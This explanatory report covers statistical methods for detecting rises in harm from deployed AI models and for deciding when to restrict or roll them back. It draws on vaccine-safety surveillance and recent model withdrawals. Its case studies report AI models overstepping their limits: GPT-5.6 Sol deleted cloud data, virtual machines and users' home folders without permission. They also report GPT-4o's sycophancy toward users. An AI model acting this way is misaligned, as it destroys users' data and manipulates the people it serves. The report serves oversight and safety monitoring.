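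Their method, called e-d-BH, keeps an e-detector for each stream and ranks them from highest to lowest. For K streams, a planned period of H days and a permitted false discovery rate of 5%, it flags the top r streams if the r-th value is at least

K × H / (0.05 × r)

It uses the largest r that satisfies this condition. With 100 streams and 400 days, a single stream needs a value of 800,000, but ten streams need 80,000 each. Strong evidence in several streams lowers the threshold for the others.

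The table gives results from 4,000 simulated runs per setting, each with 100 streams and up to 400 observations. In the affected streams, the mean rose by half a standard deviation after 100 observations.

| Rule | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Observations needed to find 80% of 10 affected streams | Observations needed to find 80% of 50 affected streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, threshold 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
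| One stricter threshold for all, 800,000 | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

The method also worked on Poisson counts in which a high count made the next one likely to be high too. When no streams changed, at most 0.07% of runs had a stream flagged at observation 200, whether there were 20, 100 or 500 streams. When half of the streams changed, the share detected by then stayed nearly constant as the number of streams grew. Many changed streams with low counts remained undetected.

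Splitting incident reports into many streams leaves low counts in each, which makes modest increases very hard to detect. If the example service divided its 20 daily reports equally among 100 streams, each would receive one report every five days. A 50% increase in one stream would then take about 600 days to detect, longer than the year of monitoring. A tenfold increase would take about five days. The combined chart would be almost useless for detecting the tenfold increase, because total reports would rise by only 9%. Separate streams are therefore better for detecting large increases in narrow categories, while the combined chart is better for detecting modest increases that affect everyone.

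Publicity can still cause false alarms because e-d-BH needs a correct baseline for each stream, even though it allows the streams to depend on one another. If a news story made users report everything more often, many streams would rise together, and e-d-BH would require less evidence from each just as that evidence became misleading. A developer who sees dozens of unrelated harms increase at once should check whether the reporting probability has changed before looking for separate faults.

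### A graded rule

A developer can reserve rollback for the strongest evidence and use milder restrictions when the evidence is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which people use AI agents for a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores an hourly limit on prompts, exempts safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand, and lifts the limit months later, once other protections are in place.

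The cost model can provide a threshold for each response. What matters is the additional cost if the response is mistaken, divided by the additional share of the harm that it prevents:

threshold = ln(216 × additional cost / additional share of harm prevented)

where 216 is the information per day multiplied by the 100 days between faults. Suppose that restricting a feature prevents half of the additional harm and costs half a day of the fault if it is a mistake. A full rollback prevents the other half but costs another 4.5 days. The table applies the formula to these two responses and sets the review threshold by how often staff can investigate.

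| Trigger | Response | Average time to a false alarm | Delay for a 50% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 3.0 | Start a review | 20 days | 1.4 days |
| Score of 5.4 | Restrict the affected feature | 216 days | 2.5 days |
| Score of 7.6, unless the review has found an innocent explanation | Roll back the model | 5 years | 3.5 days |
| The review finds the same fault in the earlier version | Withdraw the model without replacing it | Depends on the review | Depends on the review |
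| One confirmed case of a harm that should almost never occur | Suspend the feature or model at once | Depends on the normal rate of the harm | Depends on how soon the first case occurs |

The run lengths and delays ignore overshoot, and the delays assume the developer has not already taken a milder step. Such a step can weaken the evidence for the next one. If restricting the feature halved the additional reports, the service would receive 25 a day, and the score would rise by only about 0.14 points a day. It might take weeks to climb from 5.4 to 7.6, even though the fault was only half fixed. After restricting the feature, the developer should therefore start a second chart designed for a 25% increase and continue the review, rather than treat a steady score as proof that the restriction has worked.

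## What vaccine safety monitoring has shown

US vaccine regulators have used sequential tests on medical records since 2005, and their experience shows how often such tests find real harms. The best-known vaccine withdrawal, in 1999, began with 15 voluntary reports, without a formal test.

### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

The United States approved RotaShield on 31 August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the label still listed the condition as a possible side effect, with a request that doctors report cases.

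By 7 July 1999, VAERS, the voluntary reporting system, had received 15 reports. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated how many cases to expect by chance in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and in earlier years hospitals in New York had admitted 51 infants per 100,000 a year with the condition. The expected number of cases in the week after a dose was therefore

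1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

VAERS had only 11 reports of infants vaccinated before June who fell ill within a week of a dose. A MaxSPRT run on these figures would have given a score of zero.

But the comparison is between reports and hospital cases, and people do not report every case. The table shows how the result changes with the share of cases reported.

| Share of cases reported | Reports expected by chance | Probability of 11 or more |
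|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.7 | 86% |
| 50% | 7.3 | 12% |
| 25% | 3.7 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1 in 2 million |

In July 1999, CDC did not know what share of cases had been reported to VAERS, but it had reason to think the share was low. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004), VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the preceding eight years. Later figures also suggest a low share. By the end of 1999, after the publicity, VAERS had 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. CDC estimates that about half of all cases went unreported. If that estimate counts the late reports as reported cases, only about 7% of cases had reached VAERS by early July.

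The timing of the cases was further evidence of a link to the vaccine. Thirteen infants fell ill within four weeks of a dose, 12 of them in the first week. If the cases were unrelated to the vaccine and all equally likely to be reported, each would have a one-in-four chance of falling in that week, and the probability of 12 or more doing so would be about 1 in 1.7 million. This evidence is weaker than it looks because parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given a few days ago than one given last month. If they were three times as likely to report a first-week case as a later one, the probability would be 0.17%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 16%, and the timing would be only weak evidence of a link.

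CDC therefore looked for data that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota it was 292. The Kaiser rate was based on one case and the Minnesota rate on three, so neither study could establish an increase on its own. On 16 July, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine because all three sources suggested an increase and postponing vaccination would do little harm. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and better data were due before then.

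Two larger studies confirmed the risk. One compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not, and found that vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after the first dose. The other followed 463,277 children and found that the risk was 30 times as high. Both estimates were imprecise, with ranges from about 10 to more than 100, but even the low ends indicated a large increase in risk. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. The government's advisory committee reviewed its recommendation on 22 October and withdrew it, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. CDC put the excess risk at between one in 5,000 and one in 11,000 vaccinated infants. Genome Biology (2004) gives a consensus figure of one in 10,000, which many epidemiologists thought too high.

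At that rate, the trials before approval would have produced about one additional case among their 10,054 vaccinated infants. Voluntary reports were enough after release because the condition was rare, an X-ray could confirm it, and the vaccine multiplied the risk many times within a few days. CDC contrasts this with paralysis caused by the oral polio vaccine, which occurred about once in a million doses, and with disorders that develop slowly. A modest rise in a common harm would also have been much harder to detect. If the vaccine had raised the first-week risk by 50%, it would have caused about seven additional cases in 1.5 million doses, and people might have reported one of them.

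### The dispute over the withdrawal

Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but about 500,000 in Africa and Asia. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) compares these deaths with RotaShield's one in 10,000 risk of intussusception. According to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, the bioethicist Charles Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where rotavirus killed one child in 200. Weijer calculated that RotaShield would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year in poor countries even if a quarter of intussusception cases there were fatal. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of the 500,000 rotavirus deaths would save about 50,000 lives a year.

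Nobody knew, however, whether RotaShield would work that well in those countries. Vaccines often produce weaker immune responses there, and some health ministers at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2000 were reluctant to use it even after seeing the evidence, as MIT Technology Review reports. The trials that could have settled the question never took place. Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016) explain in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* that some developing countries did not want to test a product that had been withdrawn from the American market. Wyeth stopped making the vaccine, so the American decision had its largest effect on children in those countries, whom American regulators had not been asked to consider.

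Replacements for RotaShield took until 2006. Their manufacturers had to run trials of more than 60,000 infants each to show that the new vaccines were safer (*The Rotavirus Vaccine Story*). *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the rule that protected infants in one of these trials. A safety board compared cases in the vaccine and placebo groups throughout, and could stop the trial as soon as the increase became statistically significant. The designers chose not to correct for these repeated comparisons. In simulations, a trial of a safe vaccine still had only a 6% chance of being stopped, because only about eight cases were expected in total, which left few opportunities for a false alarm. If the vaccine carried a risk like RotaShield's, the chance of stopping was 85% or 91%, depending on which CDC study supplied the pattern of risk.

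Both replacements later proved to carry a smaller risk of the same condition, roughly one to six additional cases per 100,000 infants. A real increase in harm had led to withdrawal in 1999, but regulators kept the replacements because by then there was good evidence of how many children would die without a vaccine. Yen and colleagues estimate 663 deaths prevented and two caused by the vaccine for one year's births in Mexico.

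### Weekly tests on medical records

Regulators who rely on voluntary reports don't know how many cases go unreported. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and several American health care organisations set up in 1990, avoids much of this problem by linking each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses. Researchers then added weekly sequential testing, known as rapid cycle analysis (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). Each week, every organisation sends a small table of how many people were vaccinated and how many developed each condition of interest, divided by age and sex.

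The researchers first tested the method on old data to see whether it would detect known risks, and it detected the one from RotaShield. But when they compared two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the older whole-cell version appeared to cause fewer seizures than its newer acellular replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had led them to expect. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, probably because the organisations were collecting more complete data, and the newer vaccine was in use when the records were fuller. If recording improved by 50% while the newer vaccine cut the true risk by a quarter, recorded seizures would be 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times as frequent with the newer vaccine. When the researchers controlled for the trend, the newer vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures, as expected.

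Wald's test also produced contradictory results for one vaccine, depending on whether researchers designed it to detect a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. Researchers developed the MaxSPRT in response.

Routine monitoring began in 2005. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) covers three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven conditions each. The Datalink raised ten alarms, and investigation showed that nine were false. If each of the roughly 30 pairs of vaccine and condition had carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, chance would have produced one or two. Most of the other false alarms had causes that a stricter threshold would not reliably remove, including inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups.

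The tenth alarm reflected a real increase in seizures. Children who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had twice as many seizures, almost all caused by fever, as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine. That change is closer to restricting a model's feature than to rolling back the model.

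The same records can also prevent an unnecessary withdrawal. In 2005 VAERS received several reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves, in people who had received a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink had monitored the vaccine since its introduction and showed no increase in the syndrome. Davis notes that the numbers were still small and a larger study was needed, but the result reassured federal agencies and vaccination continued.

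The system can still miss small risks. Datalink data up to February 2010 showed no increase in intussusception after RotaTeq, one of the two replacements for RotaShield. Another American study estimated 0.7 to 1.5 excess cases per 100,000 infants, around a tenth of the excess for RotaShield.

### More recent evidence

Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 rapid-cycle studies published between 2018 and July 2024. All the reviewers worked for Pfizer, which makes vaccines. Eleven studies concerned COVID-19 vaccines, and 17 used American data. Ten tested the data weekly, five monthly, and one at intervals of two weeks or a month; two did not specify an interval. Eleven used a version of the sequential probability ratio test, usually the MaxSPRT. Fourteen compared vaccinated people with historical rates, and eight compared them with people observed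 over the same period; some did both.

Only six of the 18 studies followed the monitoring with a stronger study of the possible risks. The review does not total the alarms, so it cannot show what share of them were right. In one misleading alarm it describes, early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, which did not persist as more data arrived. People who get a new vaccine first may be at higher risk than those who get it later, and publicity may lead doctors to look harder for side effects.

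Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, tested whether monitoring would have given an earlier warning. They applied the MaxSPRT to vaccination and insurance records for more than 43 million people, as if they had checked every month since March 2021. The test first raised an alarm for anaphylaxis, which was already known to follow vaccination, on 30 April 2021. It first raised one for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021, among people aged 18 to 39 who had received mRNA vaccines. The Korean authorities recognised that link on 14 March 2022, more than five months later.

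The team included an inflammation of the colon, which vaccines should not affect, to see whether the method would raise false alarms. The method raised no alarms for this condition in any group, and none for heart attacks. Adjusting for monthly variation in the background rates left all nine myocarditis alarms in place but removed two of the 12 anaphylaxis alarms, both for viral vector vaccines in people aged 40 or over.

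The five-month lead is probably too optimistic. Other countries had already reported myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose it. Insurance claims can also take three to six months or more to become available, although the team tried to allow for this delay. Two of the myocarditis alarms were for a protein-based vaccine, and each came after only two cases. The team also did not correct for testing many combinations of age, vaccine and dose.

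The Korean test checked whether the rate exceeded the background rate by more than a margin chosen in advance. An AI developer with an uncertain baseline could do the same, but detection would be slower.

### How far the experience applies to AI

Vaccine monitoring starts from a known number of doses, each given on a known date. An AI developer can count conversations more exactly than CDC could count doses of RotaShield, but there is often no set period after a conversation in which to look for harm, as there is in the week after a dose. Gandhi and colleagues found no rapid-cycle studies of medicines other than vaccines, and suggested one reason is that many medicines involve long exposure and harms that appear late. Using a chatbot daily is more like taking a daily medicine than getting a vaccine. The vaccine methods work best when a harm closely follows an identifiable act, such as an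 agent deleting files, and are poorly suited to monitoring emotional dependence.

Background rates are less stable for AI than in vaccine monitoring. The New York rate of intussusception came from seven years of hospital records and was precise to within about 6%. No comparable record exists for most harms from AI models, and the mix of users and tasks can change within weeks. Even with medical records, a gradual change in recording reversed the apparent ranking of two vaccines. A developer that improves its automated filters between two model versions could likewise rank the versions in the wrong order.

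A vaccine also stays the same from one dose to the next, but a developer may change a model's system prompt or tools every few days. In the example service, a CUSUM takes about four days to detect a 50% increase, so several changes could precede an alarm, and it could be hard to tell which one caused the increase unless the developer spaces them out or tests each on a separate random group.

Compared with vaccine safety monitors, AI developers most lack independent records. A hospital records a blocked bowel whether or not anyone suspects a vaccine, which is why the Datalink could check the reports about the meningitis vaccine. An AI developer has a record of the conversation but usually not of what the user did next. Audits of conversations would often miss financial losses, injuries or crimes, so the developer may need data on these from customers, insurers or public agencies. The Datalink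 also chose in advance which conditions to monitor, but users of a general-purpose model can discover harms that nobody listed. Vaccine researchers have begun to address this problem too, and a study in the 2025 review searched more than 60,000 possible adverse events after a COVID-19 booster.

AI developers can read their logs almost at once, whereas some Datalink studies waited 12 weeks for complete records. Developers can also assign versions at random. This would have prevented the false lead about seizures, because better recording would have affected both groups equally. Most of the 18 studies relied on historical rates instead, because a health agency cannot easily withhold a recommended vaccine from a random half of the population.

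A rollback is also easier to undo than the withdrawal of a vaccine. RotaShield never returned to the American market, and in 2004 one vaccine expert doubted that doctors would forget its history even if it proved safe. A developer that has kept the newer model can restore it within hours if the alarm was false, so it can reasonably restrict a model on weaker evidence than a vaccine regulator would need. But the Datalink's record is a reason not to make rollbacks automatic, even when they are reversible. If regulators had withdrawn a vaccine at each of the ten alarms, nine of the withdrawals would have been mistakes.

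## How decisions to withdraw AI models have been made

AI developers have withdrawn or repaired several released models. Their published accounts describe staff weighing complaints rather than responding to statistical alarms, and include enough dates to estimate how long each decision took. In the best-documented case, they also explain why favourable data misled the company.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

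In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company released the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday 25 April, and staff then monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

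The first measure therefore came about two days after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI used the quick, mild response first and the slower, complete one afterwards, the same order as in a graded rule. Carrying out the rollback also adds a delay that the detection formulas leave out. If it takes a day, 100 additional harms occur in the example service after the decision.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all three. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training the update, so good ratings in the test partly showed that the training had worked and were no longer independent evidence that the model had improved. Each change in the update had looked beneficial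 separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An overall rating can improve while one kind of complaint becomes more common. Suppose the old version receives 10 thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 replies, 1 of them for flattery. The new version receives 3 for flattery but 6 for everything else, because users find it more agreeable. The total falls from 10 to 9, so the new version looks better. If the developer sorted the complaints by subject and compared equal groups of users, it would need about 23 flattery complaints across both versions to detect the threefold increase at the 5% level. At these rates, that would take about 6,000 replies from each version.

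Many people who enjoy flattery will never complain about it, so a sample of replies graded for sycophancy would probably have been a better source of evidence than complaints. If the share of sycophantic replies doubled from 1% to 2%, a Wald test designed for that increase would need about 770 graded replies. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-release checks measured sycophancy.

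The earliest warning came before release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. A developer can turn such impressions into data by having testers compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. If the two versions were equally good, the probability that 15 or more of 20 testers would find the new one worse would be about 2%.

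Accounts differ on what warning OpenAI had about sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on a New York Times report, says that an internal team warned about sycophancy in a planned update, but managers overrode the warning because they prioritized engagement metrics. In both accounts, the company trusted a measure that sycophancy could improve.

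OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases based on qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good. It did not say what level of complaints would lead it to withdraw a model.

### From rollback to retirement

The rollback solved only part of the problem because, as The Decoder notes, the earlier version was also sycophantic. In August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes among users became public, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the model available to paying adults. But in late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, 21 months after its release.

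OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o because use had declined, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatting with it each day. The Wall Street Journal reported another reason: OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o.

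Those 300 cases can't support a reliable statistical test. The group looks for cases among people who seek help, so the number it finds depends on how well known the group is. Some people also develop delusions for reasons unrelated to chatbots. According to Digital Trends, more than 900 million people a week used ChatGPT in October 2026. If one in 5,000 of them developed a psychotic illness each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 180,000 new cases a year. The 300 cases could therefore be a small part of a large harm, or include many illnesses that would have occurred anyway.

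The large share of cases involving GPT-4o is also hard to interpret without knowing how much each model was used. If GPT-4o had handled 80% of long personal conversations, about 240 of the 300 cases would involve it even if every model were equally harmful.

Comparing models on similar conversations avoids both problems, and this evidence supports the retirement better than the collected cases do. A study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI has reported that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, but a fall in failures from 14% to about 1% would be a good reason to prefer the newer models.

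The users who remained when OpenAI retired GPT-4o may have been at higher risk than its average user had been earlier, because many had chosen it for its emotional warmth. Harm per user could then have risen while total harm fell, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "concentrating". Withdrawal could also hurt those users. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and a former family therapist feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. Neither account shows how common such effects were, but both are reasons to plan support for users before withdrawing a model like this.

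### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it had evidence that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which both models continued the same internal coding sessions. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

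The card said that absolute rates remained low and advised users to supervise the model. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi used one of the card's charts to estimate that the model circumvented restrictions at this severity in about 0.25% of coding tasks, or one in 400. That figure comes from internal use, where staff often chose the highest reasoning effort, so it may not apply to customers. If it did, a million coding tasks a day would produce about 2,500 such actions.

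Customers began to report deletions almost immediately. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, said that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, apparently on 10 July, the day after OpenAI published the system card. On 13 July the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database. The Indian Express (2026) collected these and other posts and noted that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classified the deletions as an incident, but its entry adds no independent cases because it draws on press coverage.

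OpenAI explained the fault on 16 July. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for the coding tool Codex, said the company had investigated "a handful" of reports. In most of them, the user had given Codex full access to their computer and had neither a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, nor an automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

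OpenAI repaired the system around the model instead of withdrawing it. Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more safeguards in the surrounding software and more guidance towards safer settings, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that the company gave the model further safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by 20 August Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it. Codex was still using the July version of Sol on 6 August, according to OpenAI's update of that date, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

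Repairing the fault was reasonable because its mechanism was known and it occurred mostly in one setting. A rollback might not have ended such deletions. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes losing 700 GB of files to Codex running an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar loss with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

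OpenAI's response was weakest in the period before the repair was complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI agreed the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode. The company could have switched off that mode until the new checks were ready. This would have inconvenienced users who relied on the mode, but would probably have prevented most of the deletions while leaving the model available to everyone else.

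### Testing a handful of serious cases

The Indian Express was right that the posts could not show whether Sol deleted files more often than other models. But establishing what happened in a particular case doesn't require a statistical test, because the session log normally shows which command deleted the files and whether the user had asked for it. Statistics are useful for judging whether the new model does this more often than the old one.

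OpenAI has said that deletions happen "extremely rarely", but this is hard to assess because it has not published the number of Codex sessions that ran with full access and no sandbox. Five deletions among 900 million ChatGPT users would be one in 180 million, whereas five in 50,000 unprotected sessions would be one in 10,000. The rate per unprotected session is the relevant one, because most ChatGPT users never give the model access to their files.

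Suppose that earlier models deleted a user's files once in every million unprotected sessions, and that five confirmed cases arrive in Sol's first week. The table shows how the strength of this evidence depends on how much Sol was used.

| Unprotected sessions in the week | Cases expected at the old rate | Probability of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 million | 2 | 5% |
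| 5 million | 5 | 56% |

Five reports can therefore be strong evidence or none at all. Use of Sol was growing so fast that on 14 July Altman warned of possible disruptions, so an exposure figure even a few days old could have been badly wrong. The viral posts probably also encouraged other users to report their losses, so cases reported before the publicity are more informative than later ones.

A developer can get more data by counting near misses. If the automatic review blocks 50 attempts to delete a personal folder for every one that succeeds elsewhere, blocked attempts provide evidence about 50 times as fast as completed deletions. The developer also knows how many sessions the review covered. The comparison is valid only if the review's rules stay the same, and protected users may give the model different tasks than unprotected users do. Even so, counting blocked attempts could reveal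 a dangerous tendency before many people lose their files.

### Complaints that led to repairs

Most published investigations of complaints have ended in repairs. In 2025, Anthropic began investigating worse answers from Claude about three weeks after the first fault, then corrected its infrastructure while the models stayed in service. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026) notes that Anthropic described its next set of quality problems in a formal postmortem on 23 April 2026. OpenAI acknowledged on 15 May that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users, but only in a single social media post, which gives others much less to learn from than a postmortem.

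Specific complaints are easier to investigate than general ones. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* examined reports that an earlier coding model, GPT-5-Codex, had become worse. Some users said it switched languages mid-sentence. OpenAI traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that forces the model's output into a required format, and planned to release a fix within days. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so it would barely change the total number of complaints. But users almost never report a sudden switch to another language when nothing is wrong, so even a few such reports are informative.

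The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Signal | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease, then user feedback | About 2 days from full release to first measure | New system prompt, then rollback |
| GPT-4o as a whole | Reports of psychotic episodes, then lawsuits | 15 months from launch to first attempted retirement, 21 months to final one | Withdrawal, reversed once |
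| Claude, August 2025 | Complaints about worse answers | About 3 weeks from first fault to investigation | Infrastructure repairs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Deletions described on social media | About 6 days from first known deletion to explanation | New instructions, checks and training |

The delays measure different things, so they do not show which company was fastest. They suggest that staff can recognise a conspicuous change within days without a formal test. Detection took much longer when the fault affected few requests or the harm developed slowly.

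### What companies have published about rollback rules

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed eleven safety frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None of their summaries of these frameworks gives a number or rate of incident reports at which the company would withdraw a released model, though about half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents.

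Several frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for how often it causes harm, as a rollback rule would. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer, specify further precautions if tests show that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. Magic's precautions include pausing development. xAI comes closest to describing a rollback rule. It says that internal tools raise alerts when measurements cross set thresholds, but the summary gives no values.

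OpenAI publishes a statistical criterion for some comparisons it makes before release. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it compared simulated conversations with Sol and GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how easily chance could produce a difference between two proportions. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories, so some apparent changes could be false alarms. Prohibited sexual content rose significantly, from 0.05% to 0.07%, but OpenAI released the model because it judged the absolute rate low.

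That judgement may have been sound, but a developer that accepts a higher harm rate than before can no longer use the old model's baseline to decide on a rollback, because the new model would be expected to exceed it. The developer has to state the rate it will accept and monitor for anything above that. It might reasonably keep the exact threshold secret so that nobody can organise just enough complaints to cross it. It could still show the rule to an outside auditor before release, which would make the rule harder to change after an embarrassing alarm.

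### What the law adds

Laws on AI incidents require reports about individual events. The European Union's AI Act covers events that directly or indirectly cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption to infrastructure, or breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these incidents must be reported within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases.

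Those deadlines apply to high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or recruitment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's requirements for these systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). General-purpose models have separate rules, and the European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve the most powerful of them.

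California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers deception that evades monitoring, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numerical values that make up the model). New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

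Many of the harms in this history would be hard to fit into these definitions. In the EU, a suicide after months of conversations with a sycophantic model might count as a death that the AI system indirectly led to, if investigators could establish the link. It would not obviously match any of California's categories. The loss of one developer's files would probably be too minor for either law, even if thousands of people lost files in the same way.

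Legal reports are also too slow and too incomplete to replace a developer's own monitoring. In the example service, a fault would cause 1,500 additional harms in 15 days, while a CUSUM would detect it in about four days. Sidhu and colleagues compared the reporting templates of the Commission, the OECD and an American research centre. They describe fields for the timing, system, causes and impact of an incident, but none for the amount of use. To test whether one model caused more deaths than another, a regulator would have to request usage figures separately. The Commission's template does have fields for when an incident began and when someone detected it, which could eventually show how long detection takes across the industry.

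Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It can therefore force a withdrawal, but none of the reporting definitions sets a harm rate at which a model must be withdrawn.

### Models that nobody can recall

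A withdrawal works only if the developer or a regulator can stop people from using the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and neither the developer nor a regulator can delete those copies. The developer can still remove the files from its website, warn users and publish a corrected version, and a regulator can stop companies from offering the model.

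Published weights also make monitoring harder. The developer does not see the conversations, so it cannot measure exposure, audit a random sample or assign users to different versions. Victims may not know which model harmed them. NVIDIA says its models add a watermark that makes their output traceable. Sidhu and colleagues found that only NVIDIA and Microsoft explicitly described any way of attributing output to a model after others had built on it. People who control the weights may be able to remove such watermarks.

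A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own service, where it can still withdraw the model completely. At the example service's size, the MaxSPRT would have a 98% chance of detecting a 50% increase in reports within five days of hosted use. This trial would miss harms that develop slowly and any misuse that depends on removing the model's safeguards, so the developer would have to assess those risks before publication.
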